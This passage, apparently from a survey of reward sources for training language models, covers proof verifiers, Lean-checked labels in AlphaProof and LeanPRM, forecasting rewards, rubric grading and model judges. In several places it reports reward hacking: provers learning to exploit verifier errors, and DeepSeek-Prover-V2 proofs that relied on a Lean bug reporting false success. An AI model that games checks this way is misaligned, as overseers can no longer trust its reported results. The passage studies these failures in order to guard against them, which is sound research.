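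Tests of other models give mixed evidence on whether a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked every step of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Gemini caught the smallest share of wrong steps when it checked its own solutions, as we would expect if it had this tendency. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may simply be harder to spot.

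Weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model that scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench scored only 37.3 here. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks barely helped a small model, whereas more reasoning per check raised gpt-oss-120b's score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. The voting result doesn't count against DeepSeek's rule, because that rule lets a confirmed minority report overrule the majority.

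Pandit and colleagues also found that models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and they take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this baseline is low, because a verifier that passed every step without checking would be right about exactly the share of steps that were written correctly.

Kong and colleagues tested how well newer models judge 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. They selected proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed, so these were harder to judge than usual. The last column counts a rejection as correct only if its reasons also agreed with the experts'.

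| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

J, which measures how well a verifier separates right attempts from wrong ones, is about 0.52 for GPT-5.5's verdicts and 0.34 for Claude's. Both are positive, but a prover trained on these verdicts would find many wrong proofs that earn a reward. Skill at writing proofs didn't fully carry over to marking them. Faulty reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for about 30% of GPT-5.5's failures as a prover, but 88% of the invalid proofs it accepted as a verifier. The mix of errors in the test proofs may partly explain this difference.

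Models also have trouble judging how serious an error is. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes model judges that found a fatal error but still gave generous partial credit to proofs that human experts treated as broken. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in 48 proofs of USA Mathematical Olympiad problems and asked models to mark them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means identical marks, with larger differences penalised more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76, while no model exceeded 0.53 without a reference solution and marking scheme. DeepSeek's verifier also works without these, although its three-point scale requires less precision.

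Pass-or-fail marking looks better. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if three cheap models all passed it. This rule gave a different verdict from the human marker on 121 of 1,000 proofs. It passed 45 that the human had failed, but the human had given 32 of those a 4 or 5 out of 7, so most were borderline. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of the disagreements without being told who had given which verdict, and agreed with the cheap models on 18, so some of the human marks may also have been wrong.

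A verifier can also favour the work of particular models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) omits a planned comparison of models on proof problems because the affordable verifiers tested were either too inaccurate or biased towards some models' proofs.

### How much expert time the labels need

Marking every step is slow. The 1,860 step labels in Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. That may be acceptable for a test set, but at the same rate 20,000 solutions would take 50,000 hours.

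Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations, each covering a whole proof. The experts noted which errors were fatal and which were easy to repair, and suggested corrections. Most of the proofs were invalid because the team had chosen ones likely to contain errors, and a verifier trained on them accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. The team therefore had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' corrections, and stronger models checked the results. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs raised that rate to 81.4%. The final system accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. On a set of 94 proofs, it rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones, compared with 80.0% and 63.2% for GPT-5.5.

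Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, used people only to audit labels that models had assigned. Three models from different companies judged each proof five times in all, and the team kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. It then grouped the proofs by problem source, the model that wrote them and how that model was prompted. People checked a sample from each group, and if their verdicts differed from the models' too often, the team threw out the whole group.

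Twelve of the 30 groups failed, so even unanimous models can be unreliable on particular kinds of proof. In the 18 groups that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels on average. The audit took under 100 hours, while the team estimates that marking all 20,904 proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200. About 15,000 of the labels came from this procedure. Most of the rest were for published solutions, which the team assumed were correct, and for deliberately useless answers.

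The largest verifier trained on this set judged 82.4% of 238 human-marked proofs correctly, compared with 72.5% before training. It beat two of the models that had supplied its labels, GPT-5 mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%), probably because the unanimity rule and the audit had removed many of their mistakes. But the rule also removes the proofs that are hardest to judge. The training didn't carry over well to other styles of writing either. An 8-billion-parameter version gained 5.2 points on the ordinary test, but only 1.5 points, to 58.2%, when the team rewrote the test proofs in the style of an online maths forum.

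## AlphaProof and LeanPRM, with a proof checker as the source of labels

Any language model that grades proofs will sometimes approve a false one, and a prover trained on those grades can learn to exploit such errors. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is much harder to exploit. A person or a model writes both a statement and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic.

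### What Lean checks

The theorem that there are infinitely many primes can be written in Lean as the statement that for every whole number n, there is a prime p that is at least n. The proof is a series of commands called *tactics*. The first might define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Lean then lists what remains to be proved, including that p is at least n. Further tactics prove this by contradiction. If p were smaller than n, it would divide n!. Since p also divides n! + 1, it would then divide 1, which is impossible. When the list is empty, a small program called the *kernel* checks the whole proof.

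The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, so it requires no answer key, and false positives for that statement are close to impossible. Even if a proof takes years to find, the time needed to check it depends mainly on its length and the calculations in it.

Lean is less helpful when a proof attempt fails, because the failure doesn't show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove. A correct argument in ordinary language also gets no reward until someone writes it in Lean.

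### AlphaProof and the supply of formal statements

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned mathematics from a proof checker's feedback. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the most promising suggestions. The network first learned from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics, and then practised on new problems.

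AlphaProof needed far more formal statements for that practice than people had written. The team began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand, and trained a version of Gemini to translate others. To improve the translator, they had it translate problems that experts had already translated. A low-compute version of AlphaProof then tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Each translation that passed became a new training example, which brought the total to about 70,000. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.

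Many of those translations were presumably wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Lean experts judged the final translator's output correct for 60% of 50 representative IMO problems. The rate was 81.3% in algebra but 33.3% in combinatorics. The 80 million statements also included translations from earlier versions of the translator.

AlphaProof could still use the wrong translations, because it tried to prove or disprove each statement. Suppose a problem says that 2n is greater than n for every positive whole number n, and the translator leaves out "positive". The new statement fails for n = 0, so AlphaProof can disprove it, and Lean can confirm the disproof. This gives a correct label for the translated statement, though it doesn't answer the original problem.

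A program called the matchmaker chose which statements AlphaProof would try and randomly assigned each attempt to proving or disproving. It favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved in some recent attempts but not all, which resemble the effective questions of ordinary RLVR. Statements that AlphaProof repeatedly failed to settle came up less often but got more computing per attempt, up to a limit. AlphaProof learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. By the end of training, it had settled all but a fraction of the 80 million statements, so even a set that large was running short of unsolved ones.

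With this approach, the scarce resource is well-translated questions, not labels. Labels require only computing, but producing the translated questions took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 used to train AlphaProof on them. Some questions couldn't be included because Mathlib lacked much of the geometry used in olympiads, which made many such problems impractical to state.

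### Practice on variants of one hard problem

When a long search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof trained on that problem and variants of it. Gemini wrote the variants in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. Promising variants became the starting point for more, which produced hundreds of thousands for each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them alongside the original, and updated its network after each success.

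Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. The majority-vote method has the same name, but here the labels come from Lean. Unlike the machine-written problems in *MagicBeanStalk*, a variant needs no stored answer, and even a false variant can be useful.

The table shows the share of problems solved at four levels of compute, for 258 past IMO problems and 189 Putnam problems. The IMO set has no geometry problems.

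| Method | Average computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants helped a lot, but it used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as the longer search. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator also did worst in combinatorics, so a shortage of faithful training statements may be part of the reason. These figures aren't enough to establish that, because combinatorial arguments may just be harder to find or to write in Lean.

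At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. They failed to translate problem 5, a combinatorics problem, on the first day. Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but just 7% for problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. After two to three days of training on variants of each problem, it proved the right answers to all three.

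AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. This was the first time an AI system had reached medal level (Google DeepMind, 2024). In a side experiment, the automatic translator had correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof later solved.

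### LeanPRM and labels for ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians and language models write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, found a way to use Lean to label such proofs step by step:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. It pairs each sentence with the Lean code that carries it out.
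2. Lean runs the code and finds the first step that fails.
3. A second model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. If it blames the syntax, it gets one chance to repair the code, and the proof stays only if the repaired version passes.
4. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct". The failing step and all later ones get the label "incorrect".

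The team doesn't show Lean's response to the first model, because the model would then fix its mistakes or give up, and the team would lose the errors it wanted to label. The second model also discards any proof whose prose and code don't match.

The team started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, nearly all from two public collections, so LeanPRM also depends on earlier translation work. After filtering, the dataset held 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 were correct throughout. It included 152,005 step labels, none assigned by a person.

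The labels for correct proofs seem reliable. Claude Opus 5 judged a sample taken before the last filter, without seeing the labels, and disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct. But it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of these failures came from the formalization, for example when the code applied a theorem in a form that Lean wouldn't accept. In a second blind audit, Opus judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps in such classes of failure to be sound. The team therefore removed every proof whose first failure was of this kind.

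That still left many doubtful labels. The two largest classes of mathematical error, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. In each class, Opus judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. With samples this small, the true share in either class could be from about 27% to 61%, and Opus may also have missed some errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these steps were correct but their code had failed for formal reasons.

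One of their examples seems to have this problem. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 is that among more than 512 numbers, two must share a pattern, so their product is a perfect square. Removing that pair and repeating the argument gives at least (n − 512) ÷ 2 pairs from n numbers.

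LeanPRM labels step 5 an unjustified assumption, but the argument in the prose looks sound. Unlike the prose, the code appears to count the distinct square roots of the products. The argument doesn't establish that count, because two pairs can share a root (2 × 8 and 1 × 16 both equal 4²). This mistake first appears in the prose at step 6, which is where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both first objected. The benchmark counted them as wrong.

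### Lean labels against human labels

To test whether the labels were useful anyway, the team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K's human labels, each for 500 updates by the same method. LeanPRM-Bench is the team's own set of 200 held-out proofs, scored by the share of proofs on which a model labels every step correctly. The other four tests come from elsewhere and use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

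| Test | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The large lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the weakest evidence, because that test shares the conventions and some of the labelling errors of the training set. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are stronger evidence, since people marked the proofs in both, but they don't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones. The human-labelled PRM800K consists of solutions with short final answers, and LeanPRM consists of proofs, so training on proofs may explain much of the difference. Training on the LeanPRM proofs with labels from a language model would help to separate the effect of the labels from that of the proofs, but the team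 hasn't done this.

The result was the opposite on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this mainly to a difference in conventions, because Lean rejects any step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts the gap as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. Consistent with this explanation, the model increasingly flagged steps before the first error marked in ProcessBench during a longer training run. But training on sound steps mislabeled "incorrect" would have the same effect, and nobody has yet checked which of the early flags were justified.

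The practical benefit is also still small. When the LeanPRM model chose among 16 proofs of an IMO-level problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K model and 32.4% for a random choice. The team suggests using such models as rewards for training provers, where a prover would lose credit for good work if the model wrongly flagged a sound step.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

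Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems, in 13 versions with about 10,000 entries. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the computer could prove a fault, such as a statement with a counterexample or assumptions that contradict each other. These figures aren't an error rate, because the versions overlap and many of the other warnings may be harmless. Just over half of the 398 came from a single set, ProverBench, mostly because it used axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

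Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translation can therefore look right to a mathematician but mean something else. Other faults are omissions. For example, a problem may ask for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the translation keeps only the inequality.

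Faults of this kind can distort a model's score in either direction. Neither of two provers could solve any of 20 problems with proven faults. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A translation that is too weak makes a problem easier. The AI system Aristotle settled a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, number 124 in a public list. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

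Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous because any conclusion can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formula from a reference work on mathematical functions. Its Lean version had contradictory assumptions but passed a faithfulness check in which a model translates the code back into words. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory. This test catches statements made empty by contradictory assumptions, but not a meaningful statement of the wrong theorem.

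Language models can help find these faults, but they also raise many false alarms. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person still has to make the final decision.

Bad translations did little harm to AlphaProof because it was learning to prove formal statements of any kind. They matter much more when a developer uses a formal proof to label an answer to an ordinary question. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are right, and since Lean's kernel almost never errs, most of the mistakes presumably come from the translation.

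Training can also expose faults in the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one tactic report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but a model can learn to trigger false positives of this kind, so a training system needs a strict final check. AlphaProof's final check rechecked each complete proof separately and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.

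### Proofs that nobody had

In autumn 2026, Lean confirmed answers to famous questions that no person had been able to settle. On September 8, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a formal check in Lean. A month later, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). That proof came with a Lean certificate at a time when almost no human understood it. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

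These proofs were the models' results and may not have been used in training. They matter here because each is a correct label for a question whose answer nobody knew, so no answer key or expert marker could have supplied it.

At first, only 42% of OpenAI's 372 results had complete Lean certificates, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That check is manageable for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians only have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are tiny compared with 17.4 million lines of proof. Nobody could check all 80 million of AlphaProof's training statements this way.

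## Forecasting questions and rubrics, for tasks with no answer key

Lean can check only what someone can write in its language, which rules out most questions in medicine, law, business and politics. Later events answer some of these questions. For others, a developer can write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have a language model grade answers against it.

### Questions about the future

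A forecasting question asks about a future event, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister, so its writer doesn't need to know the answer. Training uses events that have already happened, but only after the end of the model's training text, so the developer can look up the outcome while the model has to predict it.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are a ready source of questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. But people write market questions by hand, so there are few of them. A model that guesses yes or no will also often be right by luck.

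Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had one language model write three forecasting questions about each of 248,321 news articles. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and picked the best remaining question from each article. After further filters, 52,183 of the original 744,963 questions (7%) remained. Each comes with background, a date by which the answer will be known, and a short answer copied from the article. When Qwen3-32B was given the source article, its answers matched the copied ones for 95% of the questions, so most of the copied answers are probably right.

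The forecasting company Mantic trained a model on a smaller set of about 10,000 generated questions covering August 2024 to December 2025, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

### Scoring a probability

Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a simple right-or-wrong mark is a poor measure of a forecast. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

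Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging at 50% would average 0.25, so an honest forecast does best. Turtel and colleagues used the negative of this score as the reward.

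Chandak and colleagues' questions have no fixed list of options, so their model names an answer and gives the probability q that it is right. A Brier-style reward gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with q near zero about 40% of the time, because an unlikely guess gets hardly more reward than "Unknown", which gets about zero. For example, if the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right and it reports q = 0.05, its average reward is only 0.0025. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for a right answer, which raises that average to 0.0525, and the model still maximizes its average reward by reporting its true probability. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

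GRPO can also distort the probabilities. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. The model gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. When the team stopped dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes produced gibberish.

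*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the distortion mathematically. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 10%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the rewards barely differ. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the small advantage of the lowest forecasts. When the event does happen, the rewards differ about nine times as much, but dividing by their larger standard deviation cancels this out. By the paper's formula, training then pulls the forecast towards about 1.2%. Subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation removes the problem.

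### How well trained forecasters do

On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues' best system scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. The system averaged seven forecasts per question and had trained on an extra 100,000 generated questions. The market price scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap to the market. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by 27%.

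*AlphaBet* trained a model that searches for its own evidence. The paper used 1,028 Polymarket events and a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors over all the options. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626. The starting score was hardly better than the 0.771 for spreading the probability evenly. To find the source of the gain, the team gave the articles found before and after training to the same set of models. The articles found after training improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

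All these models still trail the best human forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 past events, and the best model scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498, even though the test excluded events where the market gave the correct outcome a probability close to 100%. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in live tournaments in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that some developers say they are beating both prediction markets and the stock market, but these are private accounts of trading profits, which could partly reflect luck.

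### Waiting, luck and leaks

Developers don't have to wait for an outcome if they ask the model to forecast past events, but this only works for events it hasn't read about. Each new model is usually trained on more recent text, so older questions stop being forecasts and developers need new ones. A question about a policy's effects over ten years can't be labeled until the ten years have passed.

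Each question also has only one outcome, which depends partly on luck. If a model correctly forecasts 70%, the event fails to happen three times in ten, and training then pushes the forecast the wrong way. Extra rollouts don't help, because they all share the same outcome. These errors are random, so they mostly just slow learning, but averaging them out takes many questions. Repeating questions doesn't help either. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once in their Polymarket training because the model started to memorise the outcomes on a second pass.

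*AlphaBet* has the model forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. This lowered the Brier score to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when each event had one date. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra tasks gave the model practice with different evidence, but there were still only 1,028 outcomes, and luck still affected them.

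Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' pipeline selected contained the answer in their own text, despite instructions to avoid this. Training without fixing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. News articles can also leak answers, because publishers update them after the original date. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of the news and gave the model nothing from the month before the answer was due.

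Even the choice of questions can reveal the outcome. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a minister will resign before December. That question could have resolved by June only if the minister had resigned, so the answer must be yes. Turtel and colleagues kept such questions out of their Polymarket test.

Apart from these problems, a forecasting label doesn't get less reliable as the question gets harder, because the event's outcome determines the label even if no person or model could have predicted it. But the label is only for the prediction, so a model can score well with poor reasoning.

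### A rubric for a medical question

Many open-ended questions, such as how to treat a patient, don't resolve on any date. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both after reading reference answers. Rubrics averaged between seven and eight criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For each question, the model in training wrote 16 answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

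The team turned the grades into a reward in two ways. The explicit method checks each criterion separately:

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes. In the implicit method, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

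One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours to correct a dangerous excess of acid in his blood. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting too fast can cause complications. The rubric has seven criteria with weights totaling 5.3. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's measurements and explains what they mean, but recommends the risky full dose of 780, meets criteria worth 2.0 and earns a reward of 0.38. That is twice the 0.19 earned by an answer that recommends 150 without explanation.

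The implicit method gave the best results overall, perhaps because a judge given the whole answer can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. In a separate experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
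| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer. Using the same generic rubric for every question worked poorly. The rubric weights hardly mattered, and in another test scores were slightly higher without them (38.8% against 37.2%).

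These scores probably overstate the improvement in medical advice, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. In science, the team also tested on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice answers need no judge. The rubric-trained model beat the one trained on a judge's plain ratings by about 7% in relative terms there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

A published science example shows how a rubric can include a mistake. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene and how "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers, affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence saying that ethanol is better, but the rubric requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" work, so an answer that points out there is no such thing could lose credit. Most of the other criteria can't have come from the reference answer either,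 so the model that wrote the rubric must have supplied them.

*Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns texts on agriculture, law and medicine into fill-in-the-blank questions and adds a checklist for grading the reasoning. A right answer earns 6 points. The checklist adds up to 1 more, but only if the answer is right, so the system doesn't reward good explanations of wrong answers. With this training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 83.0% on medical tests, compared with 79.0% for the standard instruction-tuned version. In law, the gain was 2.2 percentage points. But the method needs a short answer, which many treatment questions don't have. For cases where only some questions have short answers, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer checking with rubrics did better than either alone.

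A rubric makes grading easier, because a small model can check whether an answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents without being able to explain why that dose is right. Whoever writes the rubric has to make the difficult judgement instead. If the writer can't work out the right answer, the rubric will leave out what matters, and it may penalise a better treatment that the writer didn't know about.

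### A stronger model as the judge

Another option is to drop the written criteria and train a language model to judge answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called RLLM. Qwen3-1.7B, the model to be improved, attempted maths problems whose answers were too complicated for a program to compare. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, marked the attempts, and Qwen3-32B learned to reproduce these marks by reasoning about each attempt. Qwen3-32B then supplied the rewards while Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 3,000 problems without reference answers.

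| Source of the reward | Average on five maths competitions |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained as a judge | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained as a judge | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4% |

Giving a trained 32-billion-parameter judge the reference answers did not improve the result further (43.2%), so a good judge could replace the answer key on these problems. The trained judge also did better than gpt-oss-120b as the direct source of rewards (41.3%), probably because it was trained on the small model's own attempts; judges trained on other models' attempts reached only 40.4% and 41.1%.

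The two rows for the smaller judge are more discouraging because they show that a model can improve somewhat by judging its own work, but training it to judge better brought no further gain. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge must be clearly stronger than the model it teaches, which rules out the method for the strongest model available.

The labels here ultimately depend on gpt-oss-120b's marks, so the judge can repeat that model's mistakes. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

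RLLM also works on tasks with no correct answer. For ordinary chat requests, Qwen3-1.7B compared pairs of its own responses and scored them from 0 to 10. Training on these scores raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 37.5% to 43.9%. Another language model decided the wins, so the result shows that the two models' judgments agree, possibly because they share the same preferences.

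### The probability of a reference answer

If a question has a reference answer, a developer can use the model's own probabilities instead of a judge. In VeriFree, a 2025 method, the model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that it would then continue with the reference answer, word for word.

This can give a signal on questions that the model almost never gets right. Suppose the model assigns the reference answer a probability of 0.4% after one line of reasoning and 0.1% after another. Eight ordinary attempts would nearly always all fail and score zero, but the probabilities show which reasoning is more promising.

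The method suits short answers best. If a reference explanation has 200 words and the model gives each one a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of less than one in a billion. An equally good explanation in different words would earn no extra reward. Yuan and colleagues point out that VeriFree still depends on verifiable data. The answer can be too hard for the model in training to produce, but someone must already have written it.

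### Whether skills carry over to open-ended work

None of these rewards is as dependable as an answer key for maths, so models should improve faster where answers are easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap would matter less if skills learned on verifiable tasks carried over to open-ended ones.

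Some skills carry over to other kinds of question. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason, on problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. Its score rose from 71.9% to 81.1% on the 2024 AIME, which has whole-number answers, and from 53.7% to 57.5% on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. In the RLLM experiments, training only on maths raised the small model's physics score from 15.6% to 18.8%. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice made a model's stated confidence more accurate on tests of general knowledge and science.

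But all of these tests have known answers. RLLM's gains on chat requests came from training on chat requests, so they aren't evidence that training on maths improves open-ended work. Testing whether it does would require reliable marks for that work, and the usual markers are language models that may share the biases of the model they mark.

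## SWE-bench and the market in training tasks

Programmers write tests to check their code. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, people report bugs or request features in *issues*, and others respond with *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the code that often include new tests. The issue can serve as a training question and the tests as its answer key, so GitHub looks like a huge free supply of checkable tasks.

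Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, measured how much of that supply is usable. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file. Then they rebuilt each project as it stood at the time of the pull request and ran the tests before and after the human fix. They kept a task only if everything installed and ran, and the fix made at least one failing test pass.

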